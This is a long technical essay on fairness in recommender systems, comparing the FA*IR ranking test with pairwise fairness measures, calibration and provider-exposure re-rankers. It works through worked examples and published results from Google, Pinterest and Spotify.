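A recommender system chooses films, products or posts for each user, usually without a search. In a 2019 Google paper, *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues wrote that Zehlike and colleagues had set out goals for fair ranking but had not dealt with recommenders, where data is far sparser. They counted FA*IR among methods for unpersonalised rankings in which the relevance of every item is known. They also objected that most of these methods need each item's group membership, which a platform often doesn't have.

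This describes the 2017 paper accurately, except that "known" is too strong. FA*IR needs a score for every candidate, but Zehlike and colleagues allow a model to predict it. A method designed for one setting may still work in another, so it is worth checking how much harm each difference does.

### One list or millions

FA*IR ranks one pool of candidates in one list, using one score per candidate, so it needs 40 scores for the 40 economists on XING. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pinterest, a platform for saving and sharing images, has over 460 million monthly users and more than 11 billion items. An item that suits one user may be useless to another, so a single score per item is not enough.

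Personalisation alone doesn't prevent a platform from using FA*IR. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, point out that a recommendation can be seen as the answer to an implicit query based on the user's profile. Beutel and colleagues similarly define a "query" as the user's features and circumstances such as the time and the device. A platform could therefore treat each user as a separate search and run FA*IR on each list.

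Anyone applying FA*IR to a recommender system would have to decide whether p applies to each user's list or to all lists together. Suppose a music service recommends ten songs to each of 1,000 listeners and wants 30% of the 10,000 places to go to songs by women. If FA*IR's test is applied to each list with p = 0.3 and an unadjusted α of 0.1, it requires at least one such song by place 7.

| Songs by women | Share of all places | Lists that pass |
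|---|---|---|
| Three in every list, the first by place 7 | 30% | 1,000 |
| Ten in 300 lists, none in the other 700 | 30% | 300 |
| One in every list, at place 7 | 10% | 1,000 |

The test fails most lists in the second row, even though the service meets its target there. It passes every list in the third row, where women get a third of what the service intended. *Fairness in Ranking, Part II* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) notes that tests of this kind don't let a later surplus make up for a shortage near the top of a list. If a platform tests each list separately, a surplus in one list can't make up for a shortage in another either. Testing each list separately makes sense in hiring, where an employer with one vacancy sees one list. But a musician has little reason to care which listeners hear her songs, as long as enough do.

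FA*IR's measures of individual loss are also harder to use in recommender systems. In a shortlist, the largest loss falls on one applicant, who may have missed an interview because of it. A song competes in many lists and may lose places in some and gain them in others, so the largest loss in any single list is a poor measure of how the musician fares overall. A platform would need running totals across lists, like those of Biega and colleagues.

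The choice between the two kinds of share depends on whom the rule is meant to benefit. Pinterest wanted to benefit viewers by showing them a range of skin tones in fashion and beauty images, so its main measure is the share of searches in which every skin-tone group appears among the top k results. Silva and colleagues applied the rule to search, related products and the first page that new users see. They argued that other users may expect their home page to follow their own interests rather than show the same variety. If the aim is to give sellers or musicians a fair share of the audience, a total over all users fits better.

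### A group too rare for the test

The group that Beutel and colleagues studied makes up about 0.2% of all items in their system. If the platform sets p to that share, the coin model gives the chance of no protected item in the first i places as 0.998^i. That chance is 0.10003 for 1,150 places and 0.0998 for 1,151, so with an unadjusted α of 0.1, FA*IR's test does not require a protected item until place 1,151. It does not require a second until place 1,944. Adjusting for multiple tests would push these places further down the list.

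Every list of ordinary length passes the FA*IR test, even if the recommender never shows a member of the group to any user. LinkedIn's minimum counts are stricter, but they too would not require a member of the group before position 500.

To guarantee one protected item in every top ten, the platform would have to raise p to at least 0.206, about a hundred times the group's share of the items. The group would then hold at least 10% of all places, or 50 times its share, and every user would get one of its items, whether or not it suited them.

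The test works much better when it is applied once to the total number of protected items across many lists. A thousand lists of ten have 10,000 places, for which the coin flips would produce 20 protected items on average, and the test requires at least 14. With a million users, it requires about 19,800 out of an expected 20,000, so it allows a shortfall of only about 1%.

The places counted in the pooled test are not independent, because a recommender tends to suggest the same popular items to many users. One hit song by a member of the group can add thousands to the total, and its decline can remove them. The total for a fair recommender will therefore vary more than the coin model predicts, and the test will raise false alarms at a rate above α. A platform could reduce this problem by estimating the variation from its own past data.

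### What an empty cell means

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) used a version of MovieLens 20M, a standard public dataset of film ratings, with about 140,000 users, 21,000 films and 10 million recorded "plays". These plays cover only about 0.34% of the 2.94 billion possible pairs of a user and a film. The average user has about 71 films on record and no record for more than 20,000 others.

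Shopping data can be even sparser. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of Amazon beauty products with about eight interactions per user, in which 99.87% of user-product pairs have no recorded interaction. The original data must have been sparser, because the researchers had already removed users and products with fewer than five interactions.

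A missing value in the data can mean several things. Steck counted a rating of four or five stars as a play and dropped the lower ones, so a film that a user hated looks the same as one she has never heard of. Implicit feedback, such as clicks and purchases, usually has this form too. Castells and Jannach explain that the value for a user-item pair is either 1 or missing.

Users can react only to items they have seen, and the previous ranker largely determined which items those were. The gaps in the data are therefore not random, and they can bias predictions as well as make them less precise. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and two equally attractive lamps, each of which 10% of customers would click on if they saw it. The old ranker showed lamp A to 900 customers and lamp B to 100, so the shop records about 90 clicks for A and 10 for B. A model that treats every missing click as a lack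 of interest will estimate A's appeal at 9% and B's at 1%. If it then ranks A first, more customers will see A than B, and the next round of data will repeat the error.

Dividing clicks by the number of customers who saw each lamp gives 10% for both. The estimate for B is still less certain, with a standard error of 3 percentage points instead of 1. If nobody has seen a third lamp, the shop has no estimate for it.

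A common way of training recommenders builds some error into their scores. Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which Li and colleagues used for the recommenders in their experiments, trains a model to score items a user has chosen above a random sample of items she hasn't, including some she would have chosen if she had seen them.

FA*IR does not correct this bias within the protected group, because it fills each reserved place from the front of the protected queue, and items that did well under the old ranker are likely to be near the front. The best-known musicians in the protected group may take these places, while a new musician in the group is shown as rarely as before.

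The XING data also has this problem, because its made-up score rose with the number of profile views, which probably depended in part on where XING had ranked people before. The problem is worse for a recommender that relies only on past behaviour, because it has no other evidence, while XING profiles also list jobs and degrees.

Beutel and colleagues addressed gaps in the evidence about users' preferences by showing some users randomly chosen pairs of items. This gives unbiased evidence, but only about the items included in the experiment.

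### A pool that is already filtered

Large recommenders can't run their best model on every item for every request. A fast retrieval stage first cuts the catalogue, which Silva and colleagues put at between a million and ten billion items, to between a hundred and a thousand. A slower model then ranks those. FA*IR's guarantee assumes at least k candidates from each group, but a re-ranker applied after these stages can use only the items retrieval passed on, which may include fewer than k from some group.

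Retrieval may return no members of a rare group. Suppose it picks 500 items without favouring or disadvantaging a group that makes up 0.2% of the catalogue. Under the coin model, about 37% of users would have no member of the group among their candidates, and with 100 candidates the figure would be 82%. Beutel and colleagues assumed that the retrieval stage was in some sense fair and called for research on what that would mean, so they didn't solve this problem either.

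Wang and Joachims (2022) proposed a remedy in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*. For each group, the platform sets a target for the average number of relevant items that should reach the second stage. The method uses past clicks to estimate, with a margin for error, how many relevant items the group's top 10, top 20 and so on would contain. It sends the second stage the smallest number of items for which the estimate, minus the margin for error, still meets the target.

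This works even if the first model underrates the group, because the method then goes further down the group's own list. In tests on a search dataset from Microsoft, only the two versions of this rule consistently passed on enough relevant items from each group. The drawback is a larger set of candidates, which slows the second stage. Wang and Joachims regard the slowdown as a useful incentive, since the platform can reduce it by collecting better data on the groups it understands least. But the guarantee holds only on average over requests, so an individual user may still get no relevant candidates from the group. The method also needs every item's group label.

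Pinterest solved a similar problem mainly by changing its search index. One method fetches extra items until every group has a minimum number, up to a limit that keeps the delay acceptable. Another changes the parallel search, in which many machines each search part of the catalogue. Each machine now keeps the best items from every skin-tone group as well as its best items overall, so the items from each group are not lost when the system merges the results. No such method can help if the catalogue contains hardly any items from a group.

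### Items without a group label

Beutel and colleagues knew the group membership of only a small percentage of items, so they ruled out re-ranking lists when they are served. If FA*IR ran on such data, it would treat unlabelled members of the protected group as non-protected. The few labelled members would take all the reserved places, which would tend to push the unlabelled members down the list. Beutel and colleagues instead changed how the model is trained, because a model can learn from a labelled sample and then run without labels.

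How hard it is to get group labels depends on the group. Li and colleagues wanted to share exposure among brands and breweries, which a shop's records already contain. Pinterest uses a computer vision model to predict the skin tone in an image, so its labels contain errors, and many images show no skin at all. Its first re-ranker left those images in their original places. It is much harder to find out whether the person who made a song or wrote a post belongs to a minority, and many people would not want a platform to guess.

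### Recommenders that already re-rank

Recommenders do use re-ranking, applied to predicted scores. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that Singh and Joachims's post-processing method can work on a recommender's predictions. Pinterest's first re-ranker was similar to FA*IR and LinkedIn's DetGreedy. It sorted images into one queue per skin-tone group and took the best from each queue in turn. Pinterest later moved to a method that weighs relevance against diversity. In live experiments on several parts of the site, re-ranking made the results more diverse, while user engagement stayed about the same or rose.

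Steck's method secures shares for a user's interests rather than for a protected group. In his example, a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film. In the MovieLens data, the most popular action film is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen within its genre as the tenth most popular romance is within its own. The user is therefore about 1.11 times as likely (2.33/2.1) to choose the tenth romance as the top action film, so the most accurate list of ten consists entirely of romances.

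To bring the action films back, Steck's method picks the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × sum of predicted scores − λ × mismatch

The mismatch measures how much the genre shares in the list differ from those in the user's history, and is zero if they are the same. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the mismatch gets. The method adds one film at a time, so the start of the list is also reasonably well balanced.

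For lists of ten, λ = 0.5 cut the average mismatch from 0.677 to 0.274. Recall, the share of users' held-back plays that appeared in their lists, fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. Nearly full calibration (λ = 0.99) cut the mismatch to 0.054, but recall dropped to 0.090. Steck had considered a statistical test of the kind FA*IR uses but chose to compare the shares directly, partly because exact tests could be too slow.

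Calibration sets p for each user from the user's history. This is reasonable for genres but much less so for a protected group. If past recommendations included few songs by women, the listener's history will too, and calibration will preserve the shortage. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, add that old preferences may be out of date and that calibration can reduce variety for users with narrow histories. They also found that most methods re-rank only the first 100 or so candidates, so the limits of retrieval apply here too.

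Spotify had this problem with content types. Its historical data is heavily skewed towards music, so a target based on past averages would leave little room for podcasts. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns the right mix for each user and situation by trying different mixes and observing the response. The system improved precision and engagement on Spotify's home page, especially for podcasts, which supports the idea that history alone can understate demand for what users have rarely seen. However, podcasts are easy to label, and the result doesn't affect anyone's legal protection.

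### What provider fairness costs on sparse data

Other re-rankers are designed to spread exposure among providers, such as brands. Li and colleagues compared several of them on three sparse datasets. They assigned each position in a list of 20 a logarithmic exposure and added up each provider's exposure over all users, rather than measuring its share of each user's list.

Their method, PFA, leaves the recommender unchanged and trains a small neural network to add a correction to each predicted score. The training rewards lists that move total exposure towards a target and penalises them for losing accuracy. The table compares PFA with FairRec, which guarantees every provider a minimum exposure, and CPFair, which treats re-ranking as a packing problem. Each cell gives NDCG, then the Gini index of exposure, which is 0 if all providers get the same amount and close to 1 if a few get nearly all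 of it.

| | Beauty products | Films and TV | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank user-item pairs | 99.87% | 99.64% | 99.56% |
| Providers | 196 | 77 | 1,645 |
| No fairness method | 0.100 / 0.73 | 0.114 / 0.77 | 0.495 / 0.94 |
| FairRec | 0.085 / 0.69 | 0.106 / 0.69 | Too slow to finish |
| CPFair | 0.093 / 0.64 | 0.094 / 0.65 | 0.391 / 0.87 |
| PFA | 0.094 / 0.63 | 0.107 / 0.64 | 0.428 / 0.85 |

PFA has the best results among the three fairness methods on every dataset. Li and colleagues call its loss of accuracy negligible, but NDCG fell by about 6% for both beauty products and films, and by 13% for beer. The gain in fairness also depends on the measure. On the beauty data, the coefficient of variation, another measure of how unevenly providers share exposure, rose from 2.07 to 2.25, so PFA made exposure slightly less even by that measure.

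The target is debatable. Li and colleagues aimed to give a third of the exposure to the 20% of providers who had been most visible, a third to the middle 60% and a third to the least visible 20%. An average provider in the middle group would then get a third as much exposure as an average provider in either other group. The method can work with other targets, but the platform has to choose one, just as a user of FA*IR has to choose p.

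The NDCG figures are also very different from those in the FA*IR experiments, where ranking by score got a perfect 1 because the score served as its own label. Here the labels are held-out purchases and ratings, and on two of the datasets ranking by predicted score gets only about 0.1. Part of the shortfall is real prediction error, and part arises because a product that the user would have liked but never came across counts as irrelevant. This is especially likely to lower the NDCG of a method that promotes little-known brands, so such a method may reduce relevance less than the table suggests. Offline data can't show how much less, since it doesn't record how users would have reacted to lists they never saw.

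The largest loss from imposing fairness was on the beer data, which is the least sparse of the three datasets but has by far the most providers. The results therefore do not show that this loss increases with sparsity.

### Principle and engineering

Scale and retrieval are engineering problems that more computing power and a better index would largely solve. Pinterest has shown that re-ranking for representation can work on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Missing labels are also an engineering problem when the groups are brands or content types. When the groups are races or genders, better software will not solve the problem, because labelling depends on whether people are willing to be labelled and whether the law allows it.

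A method that only re-orders existing scores cannot correct the bias in the feedback behind them. More data of the same kind would not help, because with ten times as many customers the shop would still estimate the two lamps' appeal at 9% and 1%. The platform has to show people some items that its ranker would not have chosen, which may reduce clicks. Beutel and colleagues show with their random pairs that this is possible, but it has to happen before FA*IR receives the scores.

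Whether to set shares for each user or over all users is also a question of principle that data cannot settle. It depends on whether the platform owes fair representation to its audience or to the people whose work it recommends. In either case, a per-list test is useless for a rare group. The queues and re-ranking step of FA*IR carry over to recommenders fairly well, but a platform that wants to secure a share for providers has to replace the test on each list with a count over many lists.

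## Fairness measured by pairs of recommended items

Beutel and colleagues studied whether a large recommender in production ranked one group of items too low. The group made up about 0.2% of all items, so they would have learned very little from counting its places in each list. They compared items in pairs instead. When a user prefers one of two items, the ranker should be equally likely to place the preferred item higher whether or not it belongs to the group.

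### Pairwise accuracy and pairwise fairness

Pairwise accuracy is the chance that the ranker places a clicked item above an unclicked one for the same query. Both must be what the paper calls relevant items, the candidates that the retrieval stage passed to the ranker. A perfect ranker has an accuracy of 1 and a random order has 0.5. Statisticians call the same quantity AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones.

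A ranker satisfies pairwise fairness if its accuracy is the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to. Clicks alone would reward misleading headlines, so the definition compares only clicks that led to the same engagement z, such as viewing time, a purchase or a rating:

P(clicked item above unclicked item | clicked item in the group, engagement z) = P(clicked item above unclicked item | clicked item not in the group, engagement z), for every z

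Pairwise accuracy is closely related to position. If a query has n candidates and the ranker places a clicked item above a share a of the others, the item's place is 1 + (n − 1)(1 − a). With 101 candidates and an accuracy of 0.75, that is place 26. Beutel and colleagues prove that under pairwise fairness, clicked items from both groups have the same average place. (Strictly, the candidate sets also have to be equally large.)

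Two groups can have the same average place but get different amounts of attention. Suppose clicked items from one group are always at place 26, while those from the other are at place 1 half the time and place 51 the other half. Both groups have an accuracy of 0.75. If users see only the top ten items, they will see half of the second group's clicked items and none of the first's.

### Two lists that both score 2/5

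Overall accuracy can also hide which items the ranker gets wrong. In the paper's example, a query has three candidates from group A and three from group B. One user clicks A1 and another clicks B1:

| | User clicks A1 | User clicks B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the list | A2 A3 B1 A1 B2 B3 | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 |
| Accuracy against all other items | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Against items from the same group | 0/2 | 2/2 |
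| Against items from the other group | 2/3 | 0/3 |

The clicked item is fourth in both lists, above two of the five others. But the user who wanted B1 got a list with every item from group B at the bottom, and overall accuracy doesn't reflect this.

Beutel and colleagues therefore define two further measures. Within-group accuracy uses only pairs of items from the same group, and within-group fairness requires this accuracy to be equal for both groups. Between-group accuracy uses only pairs with one item from each group, and between-group fairness requires the ranker to be right as often when the user prefers the item from A as when the user prefers the item from B.

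Overall accuracy is the average of within-group and between-group accuracy, weighted by how common each kind of pair is. When the user clicks A1, two of the five comparisons are within the group and three are between groups, so overall accuracy is 2/5 × 0 + 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5.

### The randomised experiment

Ordinary click records are a poor basis for these measures because the old ranker decided which items users saw. For a small percentage of requests, the researchers therefore ran an experiment:

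1. The system picks two items at random from the candidates for that request. This removes the bias from the old ranker, since an item it would have placed last is as likely to appear as its favourite.
2. It shows the two items in places two and three. This largely removes position bias, because neither item is far down the list.
3. It puts them in random order, so that any remaining advantage of place two over place three favours each group equally often.
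4. If the user clicks one of them, the system records the query, the pair, the clicked item and the engagement that followed.

The researchers can then check which of the two items the ranker would have placed higher. They can't know how much the user would have engaged with the unclicked item, so the definition depends only on engagement with the clicked one.

The experiment needs a lot of traffic, because most random pairs get no click and few contain a member of a rare group. If the candidates had the same make-up as the catalogue, a million pairs would include about 4,000 with one item from the subgroup and only four with both. Retrieval probably brings similar items together, which would make the second number higher in practice.

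### The training penalty

Most production recommenders predict clicks and engagement for each item separately. Beutel and colleagues kept this design and added a penalty to what the model minimises in training:

usual prediction error + |correlation between A and B|

For each experimental pair, A is the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's score. B is 1 if only the clicked item belongs to the subgroup, −1 if only the unclicked item does, and 0 if both belong to the same group. Training penalizes the model if A tends to be larger when the clicked item comes from one group than when it comes from the other.

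Suppose there are four mixed pairs. In two, users clicked the item from outside the subgroup, which the model had scored 0.3 higher than the other item in one pair and 0.1 higher in the other. In the remaining two, they clicked the subgroup item, which the model had scored 0.1 higher in one pair and 0.1 lower in the other. The penalty is 0.71. It would be zero if the clicked item's average margin were the same in both groups of pairs.

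Equal average margins do not guarantee equal accuracy. If the margins were 0.3 and −0.1 for one group, and 0.1 and 0.1 for the other, the penalty would be zero, but the ranker would order half the pairs correctly for the first group and all of them for the second. The researchers acknowledge that the method offers no guarantee and say they chose it because it works well and is easy to use.

Group labels enter the calculation only through B, during training, so the finished model can rank unlabelled items. However, the correction affects unlabelled members of the group only if their features resemble those of labelled members.

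### What changed in production

The researchers trained the model on half of the experimental pairs and tested it on the other half. They applied the penalty only to mixed pairs, where the gap was largest, and balanced the data so that the clicked item came from each group about equally often. The table shows the advantage of other items over the subgroup:

| Pairs compared | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
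|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

An advantage of 35.6% means that accuracy was 1.356 times as high when the user clicked an item from outside the subgroup. The paper doesn't report the accuracies because they are sensitive, which makes the result harder to judge. The same ratio could come from accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70, or from 0.76 and 0.56, in which case the ranker would do little better than chance for the subgroup.

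It may seem odd that the advantage over all pairs is smaller than the advantage both between and within groups. These invented accuracies, which roughly fit all six percentages, show how it can happen:

| Clicked item | Unclicked item | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Other | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Other | Subgroup | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Other | Other | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Subgroup | Subgroup | 0.57 | 0.56 |

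Because the subgroup is so rare, nearly every clicked item is compared with an item from outside it. The overall comparison is therefore roughly 0.65 against 0.60, an advantage of about 8%, and the 0.81 has little effect on it. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

If the real accuracies were similar, the gap closed mostly because the ranker became less accurate when users preferred the other item. Beutel and colleagues confirm that this accuracy fell to about the level the ranker achieves when comparing two items from outside the subgroup. They take this as a sign that the model stopped exploiting the difference between the groups.

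The penalty wasn't meant to change the within-group gap, and it had little effect on it. The subgroup's items are more alike, so it is harder to tell which of two a user will prefer. When the researchers removed pairs of very similar items, they found no meaningful gap.

In most live tests, total user engagement stayed about the same. This is reassuring for the platform, but the group is so small that even a large effect on the people who like its items would barely change the total.

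### Equal accuracy without representation, and the reverse

Pairwise fairness and FA*IR's condition can give opposite verdicts on the same list. In both lists below, five of the ten items are protected (P) and five are not (N). Brackets mark the items the user would click:

| Order | FA*IR's test (p = 0.5, α = 0.1 unadjusted) | Accuracy when N is clicked and P is not | Accuracy when P is clicked and N is not |
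|---|---|---|---|
| (N) P N P N P N P N (P) | Passes | 4/4 | 0/4 |
| (N) (N) (N) (N) (P) N P P P P | Fails at place 4 | 16/16 | 1/1 |

The alternating list has plenty of protected items near the top, but the one the user wants is last. If the ranker did this regularly, protected providers would get high positions but few clicks, and FA*IR's test would not show why.

In the other list, every clicked item ranks above every unclicked one, so the list satisfies every version of pairwise fairness. It fails FA*IR's test because the user wants four non-protected items and the ranker puts them first.

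A perfect ranker satisfies pairwise fairness even if users want few protected items. A random order also satisfies it, because its pairwise accuracy is 0.5 for every group. The measure protects a group from errors in the ranking but not from low demand. It suits a platform that trusts its users' choices, while FA*IR suits an employer who thinks that the scores, or the choices behind them, are themselves unfair.

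### Clicks, retrieval and calibration

Randomising the pairs keeps the ranker from influencing the data, but the data still reflect users' prejudices. If listeners avoid songs by women, a ranker that correctly predicts this will count as fair.

A missing click can still be misleading, because someone may click the second item without noticing the third. The random order stops these oversights from favouring either group, but they still push all the measured accuracies towards 0.5, which can make a real gap look smaller.

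The experiment draws its pairs from items that have passed retrieval, so it cannot detect unfairness in retrieval itself. If a user would enjoy 100 songs by women and retrieval passes on only ten, the ranker may rank those ten perfectly, but none of the pairs will include the other 90.

*Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) found that when retrieval produces very unequal candidate sets, ordering the candidates at random can distribute exposure less equally than sorting them by relevance. A random order has the same pairwise accuracy for every group, so a recommender can be fair by the pairwise measure and still make exposure less equal.

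Pairwise fairness also conflicts with calibration, a common standard for predictions. If a model is calibrated, users click 10% of the items to which it gives a 10% chance of a click. Suppose a model gives every item its group's average click rate, 10% for the first group and 8% for the second. It is calibrated for both groups, but it ranks every item from the first group above every item from the second, so its between-group accuracy is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second.

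Equal prediction errors don't prevent a one-sided ranking either. If the averages are 60% and 40%, the same kind of model has a mean squared error of 0.24 for both groups and still produces the same ranking.

Before the change, the production model ranked the subgroup's item first in mixed pairs about as often as users clicked it. With the penalty, the model ranked it first considerably more often than users clicked it. With the invented accuracies above, if users clicked the subgroup's item in 32% of mixed pairs, the model would have ranked it first in 32% of them without the penalty and 44% with it. The researchers consider the increase acceptable in exchange for making sure that users who want the subgroup's items see them. The penalty therefore also raised the subgroup's representation, although nobody had set a target for it.

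### Explicit limits instead of a fixed penalty

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, also at Google, extended the approach in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019). They object that the fixed penalty gives the user no control over the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The penalty also handles only two groups. In their method, the user sets the largest acceptable gap between groups, and training adjusts the weight on each group until the gap is within that limit. The method also works for continuous attributes such as age or income, by comparing accuracy on pairs where the preferred item has the higher value with accuracy on pairs where it has the lower one.

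The table gives overall pairwise accuracy and then the gap in accuracy between groups, both on test data. The user-set limit was 0.01.

| Task | No fairness rule | Correlation penalty | Explicit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 0.92 / 0.28 | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.86 / 0.01 |
| Matching businesses to searches | 0.70 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.05 | 0.68 / 0.00 |
| Finding toxic comments | 0.97 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.01 |
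| Finding experts, by gender | 0.53 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.10 |
| Finding high-crime areas, by share of black residents | 0.93 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.10 | 0.81 / 0.04 |

The explicit limit usually gives a smaller gap, but not always higher accuracy. A model that meets the limit in training can also exceed it on new data. In the search for experts, both methods improved accuracy as well as fairness, because the unconstrained model gave too much weight to gender in predicting expertise.

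Narasimhan and colleagues also define a version that ignores clicks and requires each group's item to be equally likely to come first in a mixed pair. This version is much closer to representation. In the two ten-place lists above, the non-protected item comes first in 60% of mixed pairs in the alternating list and 96% in the other.

### Several models, and several kinds of user

Many recommenders multiply the predictions of several models, and a product of fair scores can be unfair. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, give an example with two models. The first scores group A's two clicked items 1 and 4, and the second scores them 4 and 1. Group B's two unclicked items get 2 and 3 from the first model, and 3 and 2 from the second. Each model ranks the clicked item higher in half of the comparisons. But the products are 4 for both clicked items and 6 for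 both unclicked ones, so the combined ranking is always wrong. When group B's items are the clicked ones, the combined ranking is still right half the time.

Results were better in a real recommender with one model for clicks and two for satisfaction. The paper reports accuracies in mixed pairs of 0.586 for one group and 0.741 for the other, a gap of 0.155. Wang and colleagues trained the models with a newer penalty based on the whole distribution of score margins instead of a correlation. Applying it to a single model reduced the gap to between 0.067 and 0.088, while applying it to all three separately reduced it to 0.013. The fairness of the individual models largely carried over to the whole recommender, probably because their scores were correlated.

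*Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) shows that pooling pairwise accuracy across users can reverse a comparison between groups. In the paper's example, a group of orange items ranks below a group of blue items for every user, but has the better average position overall, 4.3 against 4.7. This happens because the blue items appeal more to casual users, for whom the recommender is poor at finding relevant items.

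The same thing happened in a real recommender. Across all users, relevant items from one group got less exposure than those from the other. After the researchers reweighted the data so that both groups had similar users, the first group's relevant items got more exposure than the other's. The pooled figure shows the exposure providers get, including the effect of having an audience that the system serves badly. The reweighted figure is better evidence of whether the ranker favours a group among similar users.

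Prost and colleagues also replaced the pair with a single random item, which the system moves up the list for some requests. If the user is satisfied with the item, the researchers look up where the ranker had originally placed it. This keeps the randomisation but measures exposure instead of the order of two items.

### Where the idea stands in 2025 and 2026

The within-group and between-group measures are still in use, mostly for classifiers. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, trace them to the 2019 recommender paper and apply them to tasks such as detecting deepfakes. When the researchers randomly flipped up to half of the group labels in the training data, existing methods left much larger gaps between the true groups. Their method trains the model to stay fair under every pattern of label errors up to a given size, which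 has to be estimated. *FairPOT* (2025) uses the between-group comparison to adjust risk scores.

Researchers also use pairs to test language models as rankers. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluations, describes a study that asked models about the relevance of two items, one from a protected group and one from outside it. The study also tested the models on whole lists.

Recent work on recommenders has often returned to measuring totals instead of comparing pairs. Li and colleagues train their correction to approach a target distribution of exposure, and *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) measures inequality in exposure with an index from economics. *BiFair* (2025) is closer to the pairwise idea because it requires similar recommendation quality for different groups of items. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) argues that exposure can be a poor guide to what providers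 gain, and measures their income instead.

Pairwise comparisons can also be combined with minimum shares. *Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024) studied rankings built from people's judgements of which of two candidates is better, when those people may be biased against a group. It tested several ways of turning the judgements into a ranking and measured accuracy separately for each group. One of the most effective was a neural network followed by FA*IR, which reduced the bias and made the ranking more accurate overall.
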